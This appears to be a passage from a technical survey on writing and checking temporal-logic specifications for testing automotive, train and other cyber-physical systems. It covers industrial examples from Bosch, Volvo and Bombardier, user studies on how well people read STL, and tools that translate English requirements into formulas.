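Roehm, Gmehlich and colleagues, of Bosch's corporate research department, wanted formulas from which a program could generate tests. In *Industrial Examples of Formal Specifications for Test Case Generation* (2015), they sorted typical automotive requirements into those about continuous signals, those about discrete events, and those about similarity to a reference signal.

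One example for continuous signals is a controller that moves a part to a demanded position without exceeding a torque limit. If the limit suddenly drops while the part is still moving, the torque must be less than 10 percent above the new limit in less than 10 milliseconds. Without the words "while the part is still moving", an if–then formula with one deadline would be enough. But a part at rest needs almost no torque and meets the requirement trivially, so a test generator should concentrate on runs where the limit drops during movement.

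To describe those runs, the formula has to recognize a sequence of five phases. The demanded position is low in phase 1 and high in phase 2. The torque limit drops in phase 3, the torque may still be adjusting in phase 4, and it respects the new limit from phase 5 onwards:

phase 1 until[a₁,b₁] (phase 2 until[a₂,b₂] (phase 3 until[a₃,b₃] (phase 4 until[a₄,b₄] always phase 5)))

This version requires the sequence to happen. The version that treats phases 1 to 4 as a condition also has four nested if–then statements. The time limits depend on the step sizes and thresholds, but the falsification tools of the time accepted only a fixed number or a single parameter as a time limit. The printed formula also limits phases 3 and 4 together to 0.1, which is ten times the required 10 milliseconds if the unit is seconds.

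In the example for discrete events, a diagnosis function may report a value only if the sensor's signal rose, stayed stable for long enough and then fell. The required output is easy to state, but describing all the relevant inputs is hard. Roehm and colleagues judged that a temporal logic formula for these phases would be impractically long, so they drew a diagram of modes with timers instead.

Similarity to a reference matters early in development, when engineers may have only a recording from an earlier system. In the Bosch example, the output must stay within ε of the reference while the reference is constant, and must reach the same value within Δt when the reference changes. The requirement leaves gaps between these two cases, which practitioners fill by intuition. MTL can't directly express that one signal matches another after a shift in time. A measure designed for such shifts can,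 but it needs a time tolerance of Δt − ε/s, where s is the slope of the reference, which the engineers' requirement didn't include. If Δt is 0.5 seconds and ε is 2 units, a reference rising at 10 units per second gets a tolerance of 0.3 seconds, and one rising at 5 units per second gets only 0.1.

Roehm and colleagues add that some requirements, such as how driving should feel to the customer, can't yet be formalized in a suitable way.

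### Volvo's requirements for falsification

A licentiate thesis from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University shows how engineers can nevertheless get part of the way. Lidén Eddeland (2019), in *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems*, starts from "the car should be comfortable to drive" and narrows it step by step. One branch ends in a rule for the accelerator pedal. If the pedal is pressed beyond 70 degrees and the car is slower than 200 km/h, the gear must shift correctly within 0.5 seconds, and the driver must feel the maximum acceleration within another 2 seconds. In STL this is roughly:

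always ((pedal > 70 and speed < 200) → eventually[0,0.5] (correct gear and eventually[0,2] full acceleration))

Someone would still have to define "correct gear" and "full acceleration". The example is invented, because Volvo's real requirements are proprietary.

Falsification tools need requirements in STL, but Volvo had them as models that compute from the signals whether a requirement holds. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and Smallbone, in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, therefore developed a method that turns such models into STL automatically. The thesis separately treats two of the difficulties in this conversion, loops in the specification and cases where the model and the formula differ in meaning. A Simulink model can feed a block's output back into itself, for example to count, which basic STL can't do.

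The real formulas are not public, but Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues published substitutes with a similar structure in *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). They generated 17 STL specifications from seven Simulink requirement models. They describe the specifications as large and meant them to test whether monitoring tools can handle that complexity.

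The Volvo researchers also tried a version of robustness that adds values up instead of taking the worst one. Which version worked better in the search depended on the model and the specification, so engineers can't rely on one version for every case.

Lidén Eddeland considers industry's lack of experience in formalizing models and specifications to be the most notable practical obstacle to model checking. One Toyota engineer needed a month and a half to learn STL, the only training time reported in these cases.

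### Whether readers can tell what a formula allows

Researchers often justify formal specifications by saying that people can read them. The case for the learned ventilator formulas rests partly on that argument. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found none that had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

They then tested 62 adults, most of them from the general public and 13 of them familiar with formal methods. The participants saw maps of a simple capture-the-flag game, each with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every movement that satisfied the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no movement could satisfy it. For example, a formula that only requires blue to fetch the flag within 20 steps permits a loss if blue can take a route past a red player,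 even though many other permitted routes win.

Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing would give 33 percent. Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so difficulty with the symbols can't fully explain the low scores.

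Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a monitor, the same mistake would produce a rule that gives no alarm during a fault.

People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Among all participants, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

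Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran the follow-up experiment in *STL* to test whether practice with examples would help. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only read the specifications. A second group also had to draw runs that satisfied the formula, three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a runtime monitor rejected any drawn run that broke the formula.

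| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs, checked by a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although the exercise roughly doubled the time taken. No group was significantly more or less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 45 percent in the first study, but guessing alone would give 50 percent in the second. If each person either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew it in about 18 percent of cases in the first study and 30 percent in the second.

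Drawing runs exposed misunderstandings. In the group without the monitor, 34 percent of the runs broke the formula they were supposed to satisfy. But three winning runs don't prove that every run wins, and participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification had often drawn runs that satisfied it.

One participant did a manual form of falsification, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the formula would allow it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by showing people runs that only just satisfy a formula, which can be found using robustness.

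These results don't translate directly into error rates for engineers, who know their machine and have more than one session to learn. Both studies included few experts, and the game was abstract. But the formulas were also simpler than real requirements, and those in the second study used only the temporal operators "always" and "eventually".

### Removing false alarms from train rules

Test engineers also have recordings, so they can run a rule on them and see where it fails. *Industrial Scale Passive Testing with T-EARS*, by Flemström, Jonsson and colleagues, documents this process for the software that controls and monitors a train at Bombardier Transportation. Trains are outside the three industries covered so far, and T-EARS is not STL, but the team had the same tuning problem as Kane and colleagues at General Motors.

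T-EARS rules read almost like English. One example requires that, while the doors are open, traction be off within 300 milliseconds. The door condition is the guard, which determines when the rule applies, and the traction condition is the assertion, which must then hold.

Flemström and colleagues judged 74 of 116 safety requirements (64 percent) suitable for this kind of test. They translated 16 of these into 18 rules, because some requirements apply separately to each of the two driver's cabs. A major challenge was matching the names in the requirements to the right signals among the tens of thousands available.

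They then ran the rules on 14 recordings of automated tests in a simulated train. A well-tested version of the software had passed all these tests, so the team treated every violation as false. The table counts the rule-recording pairs that had a violation.

| Stage | Cause of the false violations | Change to the rules | Pairs with a violation (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | | | 81 |
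| Guards and start-up | One misread requirement; unsettled signals when the simulation starts | Correct the guard; ignore the first 32 seconds in four rules | 33 |
| Late responses | Signals take time to pass through the train | Allow 200 to 500 milliseconds | 5 |
| Late end of the guard | The response stops just before the recorded condition does | Ignore violations of up to about two sampling steps there | 0 |

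Five of the 18 rules caused 70 of the 81 initial violations, since each failed on every recording. The rule for the misread requirement never applied, even in the test written for it, so counting violations would not have revealed the mistake. The team found it because they began by checking that each guard became true when it should. They looked for the root cause of any violation that remained after all these steps, and one came from an "and" that should have been an "or".

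Flemström and colleagues warn against using one generous allowance for all rules, because allowances can also hide real faults. When they tried the tuned rules on a hardware-in-the-loop bench, one rule needed another 250 milliseconds because the timing differed slightly from the simulator's. Nine of the 18 rules could not run because the recording lacked one signal that they needed.

In a second session on the bench, a test engineer injected two intermittent faults. Four rules were violated, matching exactly the four requirements that the faults broke. This was a small check, and four other rules never applied during the session, but the General Motors team never published such a check on its relaxed rules. Flemström and colleagues did the translation and tuning by hand, don't report how many hours it took, and call for more studies of whether the method is worthwhile.

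### Templates, editors and examples

Most tools are designed so that engineers don't have to write formulas from scratch. Toyota's ST-Lib and the T-EARS sentence patterns provide templates, and NASA's FRET accepts restricted English and lets the user try out the resulting formula. The T-EARS editor plots each part of a rule against a recording while the engineer types. Developers at the German Aerospace Center found RTLola's predecessor easy to build on, but nobody measured their error rate.

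*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested an interface for searching an AI agent's behavior with queries in a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. It reports that people without training in logic could express behavior this way and understand the results, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" and some ignored the constraints on what happens along the way. The task was easier than the one in the STL studies, because a query only has to match some examples of behavior.

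*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool for choosing a formula by judging examples. The user describes a requirement in English, and a language model proposes several formulas. PICK then computes traces that satisfy some of the formulas but not others, and the user accepts or rejects each trace. PICK discards a formula once two of these judgments contradict it.

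In the test with linear temporal logic, 50 online workers, who were not assumed to know the logic, judged traces of colored lights for three requirements, such as "red is on in exactly one state". They never saw the formulas, but they ended up with the correct one in 84 of 150 attempts (56 percent). In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic had written correct formulas for the same requirements 43 and 44 percent of the time. The online workers did clearly better on the "exactly one state" requirement, and the differences on the other two were not significant. The comparison also favors PICK, because the correct formula was always among its candidates, while the trained people had to write their own.

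A test with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, included a problem where none of the candidate expressions was correct. Of the people who chose from a list, 26 percent recognized this, compared with 66 to 70 percent of those who judged examples. This is probably the more important result for safety rules, where accepting a plausible but wrong formula is worse than ending up with none.

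### Translating English into STL

Several groups published programs in 2026 that translate English into STL. Researchers usually score such programs by comparing the output with a reference formula for the same sentence. Comparing symbols can penalize a correct translation. For example, *ReasonSTL* (2026) defines "always φ" as "not eventually not φ", so the two mean the same thing even though their symbols differ. A wrong translation can also score well. A formula with 300 seconds in place of 600, like the slip in the AMT teaching example, matches almost every symbol but changes the requirement.

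The same formula can have different meanings, depending on how its operators are defined. *ReasonSTL* uses the definition of "until" under which the airbag chip's spacing rule would fail at every pulse. The translators also cover different parts of the language. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) considers only formulas about the future, while the benchmark in *ReasonSTL* also includes an "always" operator for the past, which a tool such as Reelay needs.

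An English sentence can also have more than one correct translation. "The drone must reach A and then B within 10 seconds" could mean within 10 seconds of take-off or within 10 seconds of reaching A. A drone that reaches A at second 8 and B at second 14 passes only under the second reading. Scoring translations against a single reference formula would count one of these readings as an error. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, argue that such ambiguity makes one-to-one translation unreliable, and their method keeps several plausible readings.

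*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines a check on the formula's meaning with conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling error rates. Those error rates cover mistakes in translating a requirement, but not flaws in the requirement itself. The General Motors rules would have been just as strict if translated perfectly, and a perfect translation of "signal should eventually settle" would still lack specific numbers. *ClarifySTL* asks the user for the missing numbers.

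Someone therefore still has to check the result. In an experiment in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 people judged whether a statement about a function's result described the function accurately. They judged poorly and were overconfident. The statements were ordinary program assertions, not temporal logic, and the participants could assume that the function itself was correct. An engineer with a new formula and a new machine can't assume that either is correct.
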